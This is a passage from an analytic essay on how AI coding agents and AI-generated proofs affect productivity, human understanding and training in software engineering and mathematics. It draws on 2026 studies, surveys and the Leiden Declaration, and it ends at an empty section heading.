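Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that gains in coding didn't fully carry through to the software the firms produced. One explanation is that people have to check what AI writes. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

Demirer and colleagues put the general idea into a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while people put the same effort into the next stage as before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the output of the next stage is multiplied by *G*, where

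1/*G*³ = 0.75/*A*³ + 0.25

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then gives *G* ≈ 1.54, a 54% increase in the number of files that developers worked on. The measured increase was 51%. Even if *A* grew without limit, *G* would approach only 1.59 in this model, a 59% increase, because somebody still has to turn the code into something usable.

Supervised agents raised the number of files by 187%, far above that limit. The paper interprets this as a sign that agents also do some of the later work, and predicts that the gap between code and releases will narrow as they do more of it. His and his colleagues' company had already begun this shift by handing reviews to AI. The model is deliberately simple, though, and its good fit doesn't show which kind of human effort is scarce. For example, a developer working alone on a public project may have no reviewer to wait for, but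 she still has to decide what to build and when it is ready.

Review can't explain why people didn't use the new apps, because the apps had already been released. Perhaps many weren't worth using. When an app takes a weekend to build instead of six months, people will publish ideas they would once have dropped. The growing share of apps with almost no ratings is consistent with this explanation.

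The number of apps that find users can rise even as the share falls. If new Apple apps rose from 40,000 a month to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 14,000. Some people may well have found an app that suited them better than anything available before, even though total use didn't grow. Demirer and colleagues dismiss this possibility too quickly when they treat the falling share as evidence against it.

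Limited demand would produce the same flat totals even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. People have limited time for apps, and only a few apps can appear at the top of a search page. Demirer and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish limited demand from poor quality with their data. The distinction matters because better agents might improve the apps but couldn't give people more time to use them.

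It may also be too early, since developers had been using agents for barely a year when the data ended, and three months is a short time for an app to gain users. He and colleagues compare the situation to the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only after the firms reorganised their work and trained their staff. If delay is the main reason, the apps of 2025 should gain more users in their second and third years than earlier apps did at the same age.

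These explanations are compatible, and they probably matter at different stages. The evidence for a shortage of human effort is strongest for the stage between writing code and releasing it, where two large studies of firms found reviewers under strain. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap between release and use is due to weak apps, crowded app stores or the short time since agents arrived.

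## What people learn by doing the work themselves

Mathematicians who found their own proofs and programmers who wrote their own code usually became better at it, an improvement that a count of theorems or releases doesn't measure. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao calls this training one of the major implicit goals of a research project, for its readers as well as its authors.

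### How delegating one task affects the next

Suppose a junior programmer asks a model to change a hospital's scheduling program so that it pairs every trainee with a supervisor. The code works and she merges it without studying it, so she understands the program less well than if she had written the change herself. A month later the model writes new holiday rules that occasionally leave a trainee without a supervisor. She is less likely to notice the mistake, and if she accepts this change too, she will understand the program even less.

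First Proof's referees found AI solutions that skipped the hardest step by appealing to "standard arguments". A doctoral student who has worked through such steps herself will probably be suspicious, but one who has always had a model supply them may not notice that anything is missing.

The first claim in this argument is that people understand work less well when they delegate it, and the second is that this makes them worse at judging later work. Experiments on programmers support the first claim fairly well. There is much less evidence for the second. In mathematics, the evidence for both is mainly what teachers and researchers remember of their own training.

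### What an unsolved problem teaches

Gowers's childhood attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how somebody can learn from a problem without solving it. He wanted to know whether the difference between two consecutive cubes could itself be a cube, so he worked out some of the differences. He didn't yet know how to write the question in algebra, as 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 = *m*³ with whole numbers. He stared at the differences and at some point took the differences of those, which led him to his discovery about *n*th powers. If he had got the answer from a model, he would have had no reason to study the differences.

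Gowers warns that after half a century his story is a reconstruction of what probably happened. He was also an unusually talented child, so his experience is weak evidence of how much an average student gains from failing. But mathematics teachers rely on the same effect whenever they set an exercise. They already know the answer, so the student's solution has very little value except as practice and as evidence that she can solve the problem.

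Teachers can reuse exercises every year, but a doctoral student normally needs an unsolved problem. On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao wrote that people were now mining the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean running short of drinking water. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding an extremely distant digit of π, but most such problems are too easy or too hard to learn anything from, or are unconnected to other questions.

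In the same thread, Tao observed that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began with a rumour. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. AI companies also don't disclose their failures, so nobody knows where the line is between problems AI can solve and those it can't. Supervisors need thesis problems that will stay open for several years, and they can do little more than guess which ones will.

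Other mathematicians worry less about running out of problems. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) points out that OpenAI's October papers barely touched the general problems of the Langlands program. He writes that even if the papers had solved all of them, calling number theory finished would be as naive as saying that the periodic table had solved chemistry. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) told an audience in October that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved and that the frontier will always expand.

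These positions are compatible, because mathematics could have endless problems and still run short of ones that suit beginners. A problem that the best models can't solve may well be too hard for a second-year doctoral student too, although what is hard for models isn't always hard for people. For example, none of the four systems tested solved First Proof's metric geometry problem, even though it has a short human proof. But a later system reportedly solved it within months, so a student couldn't have relied on it remaining beyond AI's abilities.

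### Students who are losing heart

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed early-career mathematicians in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department, followed by a letter to it about the problems AI was causing. The questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 universities replied, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Nearly 70% said they had become less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the pace of AI was draining their motivation for research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected academic posts to become harder to find.

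People who were upset about AI had more reason to answer, so these percentages probably overstate how common such feelings are. The survey also can't show how many respondents will actually leave, or whether those who use AI are learning less. But respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unlikely to have made them less upset.

Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes similar reactions among her students at Berkeley. One said that now that models could do everything from a prompt, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all". Many undergraduates in her lab who would once have applied for doctorates now prefer to go straight into industry. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that even without careless delegation, learning can be lost when students decide that the training isn't worthwhile and don't pursue it.

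Students who do want to learn may also feel they have to work quickly. Of the respondents who used AI in their research, more than half said they didn't like it. Yet more than 60% paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If that is right, telling students to do more of the work themselves will achieve little while hiring committees still compare them by their papers.

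### Looking for errors in your own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested directly whether people understand the software they produce with AI. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks in Java: removing the final line break from a piece of text, calculating grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and didn't tell participants that the study was about understanding.

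Once a participant's two programs had passed a set of tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each. The participant then had to find them, along with five errors in a finished solution to the third task.

| | Wrote the code alone | Used the chatbot | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
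| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last row adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. Participants needed about 22% less time per error in code they had written alone than in code they had produced with the chatbot, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%. They still needed much less time per error in code they had produced with the chatbot than in code they had never seen. By this measure, working with the chatbot gave them about five-sixths of the advantage over unseen code that they got from writing the code alone.

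The chatbot also saved them time. Programming took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, while the later search took only half a minute longer. A programmer would have to go back to the code about 20 times before the extra searching cancelled out the roughly ten minutes saved. This estimate leaves out the errors she would miss, any one of which could leave a ward without nurses.

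The participants didn't make up for their weaker understanding by checking more. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two programs, and ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done", one said, and called it a problem for their future self. An analysis not planned in advance suggests that understanding was worst among people who used most of the chatbot's code unchanged and copied the task description into their prompts.

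Several features of the experiment could have made the gap smaller or larger than it would be in ordinary work. The programs were tiny, and participants looked for errors in the same session, while they still remembered much of the code. They said they had recognised from memory 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's, so the test measured recall as well as understanding. Unlike programmers who will have to maintain a program, they also had no reason to study code they didn't expect to see again. The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a model much weaker than current ones, with its reasoning mode turned off. Oertel and colleagues note that a better model might leave people with less to correct and therefore less to learn, but might also write code closer to what they expect.

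*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Oertel and colleagues summarise, came closer to testing whether people acquire a lasting skill, rather than whether they can find errors in a program they have just finished. In the study, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without, then took a quiz. Those who had the assistant scored lower, especially if they had let it write the code. This is better evidence about training because the developers had something new to learn. But a quiz on one library can't show whether the lower scorers would have caught up after using the library for a few months.

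The other experiments in the summary are also small, and they don't all agree:

- Qiao and others gave 15 people tasks in an existing program. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their understanding of the program.
- Alakmeh and others found no major difference in understanding among 21 people with and without AI. But those who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and struggled to apply what they had done to new tasks.
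- Balepur and others compared two kinds of AI. Of 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their own code, and about what it was for, than those who used a chatbot.

The comparison between agents and chatbots is the most relevant to current practice because most professional developers now use agents. It suggests that people may learn less as their tools do more of the work. If so, the problem is probably worse than the experiment with Qwen3 indicates.

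### What programmers say about losing their skills

None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether weaker understanding made them worse at supervising AI. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026. These were mostly articles by software practitioners about their work, with some company publications and preprints.

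Many of the writers describe a gap in understanding that stays hidden until somebody has to change the code or deal with a failure. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Another argues that supervising the model Claude "requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse". A third accepted features without reviewing them and then got lost in their own projects. Tavantzis and colleagues draw on such accounts to suggest a loop in which programmers who no longer understand their systems depend on AI for decisions they can't evaluate. They say researchers still have to test whether this happens.

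The review isn't a survey and has no comparison group. Its authors searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find programmers who had noticed no problem, and they deliberately don't report how often each complaint occurs. The sources also aren't fully independent, because many respond to a February 2026 post by Storey, who popularised the idea of cognitive debt and is one of the review's authors. The accounts explain how the loop could work, but they are poor evidence of how many programmers it affects.

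### Can people learn in other ways?

AI can teach as well as do the work. Six of the participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment said they used models to help them understand code, and some of the practitioners have agents quiz them before they commit a change. In the Copilot experiment, people who frequently checked the tool's work understood the program better, although they may have been more careful programmers to begin with. In earlier research on memory, people who handed part of a task to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming. If this carries over to programming, someone who uses AI with the intention of learning may lose very little. But employers and supervisors usually ask for the finished work, which a model can supply whether or not anyone intends to learn.

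A second reply is that people needn't mourn skills that machines have made obsolete. Habitual use of satellite navigation appears to weaken spatial memory, but most drivers accept that. *Navigating the AI Crisis* (Aougab, 2026), a guide for mathematics students, discusses a closer case: computer algebra systems, which took over many calculations decades ago and left mathematicians free to ask different kinds of questions. Yet nobody seriously proposed that universities stop teaching integration. Aougab can't remember ever needing to solve a differential equation exactly in his research, but says practising this helped him develop as a mathematician.

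His example shows that a skill can be useful as training even if it is useless for getting answers. The same could be true of writing code by hand, if that is how programmers learn to recognise a bad design. It would no longer be true if they could learn this just as well by reading and criticising agents' code, which is part of the argument in the third reply.

On this third view, people will move to higher-level skills. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to spend less time competing to prove theorems and more on judging, interpreting and connecting what AI produces. Sekharan and Thiruvathukal want a similar change in computing, but they would still have students read and debug code from the start. They are probably right. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated their coding ability one point higher on a five-point scale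 needed about 37% less time to find each error, while those who rated themselves higher at using language models did no better. The experiment relied on self-ratings from 35 people, but the result suggests that skill in directing a model doesn't replace coding skill when something goes wrong.

Ranade raises a different problem for this view. She expects companies to create benchmarks for asking good questions and explaining clearly, and models to then become good at both. People who moved up to higher-level work might have to move again before they had mastered it. Aougab would answer that a machine can't, by definition, be better than people at people talking to one another. On that argument, conversation about mathematics remains worth doing, though universities may not pay for it.

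### What each field stands to lose

In software, losing this understanding matters to users only if people still need it for some task, such as repairing a program when agents fail, choosing between designs, or taking responsibility for the program. Responsibility is the hardest to hand over, because an engineer who can't follow a program has to rely on tests or another model's opinion when she vouches for its safety. Hardly any of this applies to a prototype that a team will throw away next week. Some of the practitioners accept a shallower understanding of such code but insist on a deeper one for code that handles payments or deletes data.

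For mathematicians who see understanding as the aim of their subject, a loss of understanding is harmful even if it causes no problems later. If students in 2035 understand less number theory than students in 2025, mathematics is already worse off on this view, however many theorems the journals contain. One student who learns less makes little difference, but a community can't replace its experts without training many more people than will become leading researchers. Ranade compares this to basketball, which needs a whole generation of school and college players to produce one Steph Curry.

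Even someone who only wants answers from mathematics has a practical reason to care about human understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so society can't simply send mathematicians its questions and wait for answers. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since a meteorologist knows that she wants a better forecast. It is more plausible for the people who decide which mathematical questions to ask next, most of whom learned to judge that by working on problems themselves.

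## Whether the two fields really differ

According to premise 5, the output is closer to the purpose in software than in mathematics, so software loses less when AI supplies the output without the understanding. Current tools are a poor test of this because they still make mistakes, which give people in both fields a practical reason to understand the work. It therefore helps to imagine tools that never fail.

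### A sealed machine and a maintenance agent

Suppose a sealed machine settles every conjecture mathematicians type into it. It answers "true" or "false" and supplies a proof that Lean accepts but no person can follow. (Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms leave some statements undecided, so the machine could settle only the others.) Suppose also that a maintenance agent keeps all software running and changes it on request, while no person understands how any of it works. If the hospital asks for every trainee to share a shift with a supervisor, the scheduling program arranges this from the next morning. Assume for now that neither machine ever fails or can be taken away.

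The sealed machine would let mathematicians remove "assuming the conjecture is true" from their theorems and let engineers find out whether a method they rely on always works. But people would have to trust the machine and Lean for each answer. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special because they give people reasons, independent of anyone's testimony, to believe a statement. A proof that nobody can follow doesn't give anyone such reasons.

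Mathematicians would also find it harder to know what to ask. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, shows how easy it is to make up a concept by defining a "Goedecke set", which contains every natural number whose digits add up to a prime. It includes 12 but not 13. "Who cares?" he asks. The machine could settle a thousand questions about these numbers without anyone learning whether any of them was worth asking. Wolfram (2026), in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, puts the imagination that guides such questions at the core of pure mathematics.

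The maintenance agent leaves much less to complain about, since a nurse with a good rota would struggle to say what was missing from it. The agent changes the program well without anyone who has the program's theory, which Naur argued was necessary. Programmers who loved the work have still lost it, and the hospital has lost the chance to discover, while someone was writing the program, that two of its wards follow incompatible rules.

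| | Sealed machine | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people have | An answer to every question they ask | Programs that work and change on request |
| What they lack even if nothing fails | Knowing why the answers are true and which questions matter | The satisfaction of programming, and what organisations learn by doing it |
| What could go wrong if it can fail | New answers stop coming | Hospitals, banks and power grids stop working, and nobody can repair them |

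The last row shows that software carries more risk if the system fails. If the sealed machine broke down, its old proofs would still be on disk and Lean could check them again, but if the maintenance agent broke down, patients could die. While both systems work, though, mathematics lacks more of what people want from it. According to Premise 5, the break "costs less" in software, which is plausible for missing value and probably false for risk. Society might have stronger reasons to pay for human understanding of hospital software than of number theory, even if nobody wants to understand the software for its own sake.

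The second thought experiment also assumes that people know what to request. Nurses will notice an empty ward but may miss that the program gives the newest staff the most night shifts. Even with a perfect agent, somebody has to understand what the program does, though they don't need to understand how the code does it.

### Code that runs and code that waits

Dan Abramov, a programmer who calls himself a "math noob", has already used AI much as people would use the sealed machine. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how he spent a month of his free time getting AI to prove a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. It concerns the omnific integers, a number system that includes infinitely large whole numbers. The conjecture is that if *ab* = *cd*, there are integers *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* such that *a* = *ef*, *b* = *gh*, *c* = *eg* and *d*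 = *fh*. Among ordinary integers, for example, 4 × 15 = 6 × 10, and *e* = 2, *f* = 2, *g* = 3 and *h* = 5 work.

Abramov found the idea of solving a problem without understanding its substance "rather absurd", which made it more appealing to him. He ended up with a Lean proof that passed the mechanical checks. If he had ended up with a working app instead, few people would have asked whether he understood it. If the proof is correct, as he believes, Conway was right, but someone still has to find out whether the proof contains an idea that mathematicians can use.

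Bessis best explains why the two cases feel so different. Ordinary code is good if it compiles, runs smoothly and satisfies its users. Lean code, he writes, "never runs anywhere". It sits in a repository until someone imports it to formalise another theorem, perhaps decades later. Users will report a program's faults, but nobody will report that a Lean proof is too narrow to reuse or obscures its one good idea, because these flaws don't cause failures that a user would see.

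Users correct a bad program whether or not its programmers care about them, but only people who try to understand a proof can discover that it is hard to learn from. This is the strongest version of the contrast between the two fields because it doesn't assume that mathematicians have nobler motives than programmers.

However, Bessis is comparing a library with a finished application. Programmers write libraries too, and a library that handles dates does nothing until another program imports it. The people who write it have to guess what future programmers will need, and a confusing design can survive for years because it produces no visible error. A Lean library also has some users now, since, as Bessis points out, AI systems couldn't formalise proofs without the clean definitions in Mathlib. So the contrast is between work that someone uses directly and work that other people build on,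 and both fields contain plenty of each.

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two models of progress in a way that also supports the contrast. On the "checklist model", mathematics progresses as people prove the major problems on a list. On the "generative encounter model", it has no fixed end, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes and experience. The sealed machine would complete the checklist but might add very little to open-ended progress. A software team's list of requested features is much closer to what its customers want, although customers also change their minds once they have used a program.

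### The same complaint from programmers

Goedecke thinks people are too quick to dismiss the medallists as one more profession that resents automation. He reads their complaint as a lesson for every field in which outsiders judge experts by results they can recognise. Like Bessis, he thinks famous problems let people reward ideas they couldn't judge. If AI solves the problems "the hard way", without intuitive new ideas, the companies get the prestige and such ideas go unrewarded.

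The same thing can happen when the hospital hires a programmer. A few years ago, a polished app in her portfolio was decent evidence that she could design a system, find its faults and keep it working. Now it may show only that she has access to an AI tool. This is compatible with Goedecke's claim that software engineering "does not have the same structure as mathematics", because a sign of expertise can fail in the same way in two fields even if people want the expertise for different reasons.

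He is also unsure whether the complaint is right about mathematics, because it's unclear that AI proofs lack new ideas. He gives almost no weight to arguments that language models can never produce new ideas, because he has watched similar predictions fail within months. Chess players have learned from the style of computers that beat them easily, and video game speedrunners now perform moves that once only software could manage. Both groups still compete in human-only events. These examples show that people can learn from stronger machines, but competitive players already had an audience that wanted to watch people play, while mathematicians would have to persuade universities to pay for mathematics done only by people.

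Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade article *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, goes further than Goedecke and applies the declaration directly to development teams. A team can close a ticket (a request for a piece of work) with a correct result without anyone learning anything about the system. This doesn't matter for one ticket, but over two years, he argues, it separates a team that understands its system from one that merely signs off results. Closed tickets, generated lines, consumed tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) and passing tests are all stand-ins for something else. Passing tests, for example, don't show whether anyone has a feel for where the product tends to break.

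Cornelißen suggests that developers ask whether they could explain what the agent built last week without rereading it. If they can't, he says, it isn't a moral problem, but they won't be ready when the system fails at three in the morning. This is sensible advice, but his parallel with mathematics stops here, because his reason for understanding the system is that it may break. He writes that the result was never the goal, yet the hospital wanted the result. The medallists would still want to understand a proof even if, as in the thought experiment, the maintenance agent never failed and developers no longer had his reason to understand the system.

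### Cases that don't fit

Applied mathematics most obviously complicates a contrast between each field as a whole. Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, worries about the flood of AI proofs but says it would be "absurd to deny" that problems with urgent applications will benefit. Bessis describes pure and applied mathematics as different compromises between intelligibility and usefulness. He considers it rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations that govern hot plasma if this brings fusion power sooner, even if people need a century or two to understand the solution, but he wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis.

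Even when an answer is useful, people may still need to understand the question. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that divides public services among several districts and proves that no permitted plan costs less. Residents in some districts object because they would have to wait far too long. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the plan costs £10 million and leaves one district waiting 40 days. If planners add a rule that nobody may wait more than 15 days, the cheapest plan costs £11 million. The machine can prove that both figures are correct, but the proofs can't show whether cutting the wait by 25 days is worth £1 million. To discuss that, residents and planners need to know what the model includes and leaves out, but they don't need to follow the proof. The same is true of the hospital and its scheduling program, so this part of applied mathematics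 is very much like software.

Lattice cryptography looks more like pure mathematics but has immediate consequences. It protects messages with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers expect these problems to remain hard even for quantum computers. Suppose an AI system finds a new quantum attack on some of them, with a proof that Lean accepts but nobody yet understands.

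Suppose also that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency, but far faster than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives about 10³⁰ steps, while the exponential formula 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives about 10³⁰¹. If cryptographers can show that the attack doesn't break the encryption standards in use, organisations that rely on those standards benefit from knowing this, whether or not the proof has taught anyone anything.

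But somebody may later improve the attack. To judge how much it could improve, and whether a later version could work against the standards, cryptographers would need to know why it works and which features of a lattice it exploits. Even cryptographers with no interest in understanding for its own sake would therefore need more than an unexplained verdict to plan for the next attack.

Safety-critical software is a harder case because someone has to answer for it. Suppose the maintenance agent maintains the software for a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream. The profession's code of ethics requires engineers to have good reason to believe that the software they approve is safe, and the agent's record of ten years without a failure might be reason enough. But if a patient then dies, the family will want to know why the pump gave that dose, and the agent's record won't explain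 that.

Formal verification could narrow what the engineer has to understand. If she has a Lean proof that the pump never exceeds its dose limit, she can vouch for that without being able to follow the code. She still has to explain why the limit is right for a child and what the pump should do when a sensor fails. Her understanding helps her protect patients and account to the people affected, which she would still have to do even if failures were extremely rare.

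Whether a scientist needs to understand her code depends on what she uses it for. A weather model that forecasts tomorrow's storm is useful if its forecasts are good. If she uses the same model to explain why storms are getting stronger, she has to know which processes it represents and which it leaves out. Otherwise she can't tell whether she has learned about the atmosphere or the code. A biologist whose script discards a tenth of the samples needs to know why before she publishes the average of the rest. In both cases, the program is part of an argument about the world that the scientist has to be able to defend.

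Mathlib looks like a software project, since its contributors write code, review one another's changes and maintain clean interfaces. But many of them want it to help people understand mathematics, and they object to code that only certifies a theorem. Bessis quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who says library mathematics should be "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". A software architect could ask the same of any library. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, which Mathlib represents, and a layer he calls "Mathslop", of results that people know are correct but have never understood. An engineer could use either layer to confirm a bound, but a student could learn only from the intelligible one.

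### If AI can also explain

All of this assumes that AI will keep producing proofs without explaining them. Doğan, the Munich postdoc who faulted the declaration for proposing no changes, asks in Proofs and Prompts why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain bad at explaining them. This is the deepest objection to the medallists' argument, because if AI explains as well as it proves, its output will include what they said was missing.

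The proof of the Riemann hypothesis began as almost a real sealed machine, but not for long. Alpöge predicted that his argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records what happened over the next five days:

| Date in November | What appeared | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Alpöge's Lean proof | About 17 million lines |
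| 21 | First version of Rubinstein's written guide | 164 pages |
| 22 | Second version of the guide | 265 pages |
| 25 | Shorter Lean proof, readable edition | About 300,000 lines |
| 25 | Shorter Lean proof, compact edition | About 76,000 lines |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce the shorter Lean proof. It proves the same theorems, and its compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original. In April, Bessis judged that AI models could hardly turn a formal proof into something fit for a library. That judgment already looks dated, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily better suited to a library.

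Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote the guide with three AI tools to help him study the proof. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about prime numbers. That inequality depends on 13 further hypotheses, which the guide states in classical terms but doesn't prove outright.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the same proof, summarises the argument in three steps. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The first step bounds sums over prime numbers, the second uses this bound to rule out zeros on one side of the line, and the third uses symmetry to rule them out on the other. Mathematicians already understood the last two steps well, and almost all the difficulty lies in the first.

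Both explanations appeared very quickly, and both leave the hardest part to the Lean code. First Proof's referees had complained of a similar problem, though the guide and the map mark what they leave out. The explanations are evidence that AI can help people explain a proof, but neither yet explains the part that mathematicians most want to understand.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests how a machine might search for a better explanation. His doctoral thesis in the 1980s was about how a computer could understand programs. His system looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a call to a shared library, which made the program shorter and easier to follow. For example, if the hospital's program contains the same rule about night shifts in 12 places, one named routine can replace them all. Letovsky thinks an opaque proof may likewise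 have an equivalent that is easier to understand. He thinks a proof's length, when readers can take a shared library of concepts for granted, is a good first measure of how easy it is to understand.

If Letovsky is right, programs and proofs become comprehensible in much the same way, which counts against a deep difference between the fields. But length alone is a poor guide to how comprehensible a proof is. The readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. The two proofs that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 are about equally short, yet only one explains why it is true. That proof saves space only when someone also uses its factorisation to prove several other facts. Letovsky mentions work by Aksenov and others on compression across mathematics as a whole, which seems the more promising version of his idea.

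Nobody has given a good reason why AI should be unable to explain mathematics. It may learn to do so more slowly than it learns to prove theorems, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but has no comparably easy test of whether it is clear. For now, explanations need checking as well. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses models to explain mathematics he doesn't know, and that they still need considerable supervision. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself.

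A proof can have a perfect explanation that nobody has understood. Suppose somebody opens the sealed machine, and every proof comes with the best lecture course anyone could write. If nobody attends the lectures, people understand no more than before. In his announcement, Alpöge called it routine to produce a huge, unreadable document with enough detail, but wrote that he still intended to do his best "to understand and impart understanding" of the argument.

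Human reading time then becomes the limit. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what used to take hours. If those tasks now took no time, a 50% gain would mean that the other work had taken two-thirds of the original time. Some of that work, such as writing and reorganising, may become faster too. But dynomight counts understanding the mathematics as part of doing it, so productivity will have some limit however good AI becomes, though perhaps a much higher one than today's.

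András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, accepts most of this but doesn't want to slow AI down. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He says the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. This is a good answer for anyone who wants understanding, provided enough people still have the training and motivation to follow the explanations. It is a weaker answer for someone like Tsimerman, who wants to solve the problem himself.

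Explanations on demand would help software engineering more completely than pure mathematics. If the maintenance agent could explain any part of the scheduling program whenever the hospital asked, people could leave most explanations unread until they had to make a decision. They would still need to know enough to ask, and a team can't learn a whole system while it is failing. But if no question about the holiday rules ever came up, nobody would regret not having studied them. In pure mathematics, the main aim isn't met if nobody reads the explanation.

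### What is left of the contrast

The same program or theorem can be wanted for its results or for the understanding it gives, depending on who wants it and why. A useful test is whether that person would still want to understand it if it could never fail. The forecaster probably wouldn't, but a scientist who runs the same weather model to study storms would. A student who writes a compiler to learn how compilers work gains nothing from an agent's better one. The difference therefore depends more on how people use the work than on which field it comes from, and premise 5 is false if it is meant to cover everything that mathematicians and programmers produce.

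A weaker version of the distinction still holds. People want most software for what it does, so understanding it is mainly a means to that, even when they badly need it. In much of mathematics, understanding is an end in itself. Nobody has measured how much, and the share may be smaller than the medallists' declaration suggests, since many mathematicians work on problems from science and industry. But a large part of pure mathematics currently has no users outside the field. A program that produces a hospital's rota is useful even if nobody can understand it, whereas an incomprehensible proof of a statement that nobody needs gives people little beyond the knowledge that the statement is true.

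## How to measure success in each field

If people want software mainly for what it does, and much of mathematics for the understanding it gives, they need to measure success differently in each field. A hospital needs to know whether its scheduling program staffs every ward and will still do so after the next change, while a mathematics department needs to know whether anyone understands its theorems. Mathematicians and programmers have proposed many ways to check these things, but all of them take time and can be gamed.

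### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* contains the broadest proposals for mathematics. It grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group of 16 worked on the text for the next eight months. When the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, the union's vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that the future of research "must be guided by human judgment".

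Most of the 23 recommendations concern conduct, and none proposes a score. Authors should disclose the tools they used, take responsibility for correctness, and try to find and credit the sources of their ideas. If they can't trace a source, they should say so in the paper. Professional organisations should set standards for results obtained with automated tools, and the working group suggests that these might include a human description of the central arguments. Press releases and blog posts can support peer review but not replace it. OpenAI's October manuscripts, which were missing attributions, would not have met several of these standards.

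Authors can disclose their use of AI in a few minutes, but other people can hardly check what they write. An author who got her main idea from a model can write that it helped with drafting. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) predicts that once departments use disclosures to judge people, authors will write them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. Tao thinks mathematicians should avoid covert use of AI "at all costs", but a hiring committee that marked candidates down for honest disclosures would encourage it.

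### Tao's talk rule

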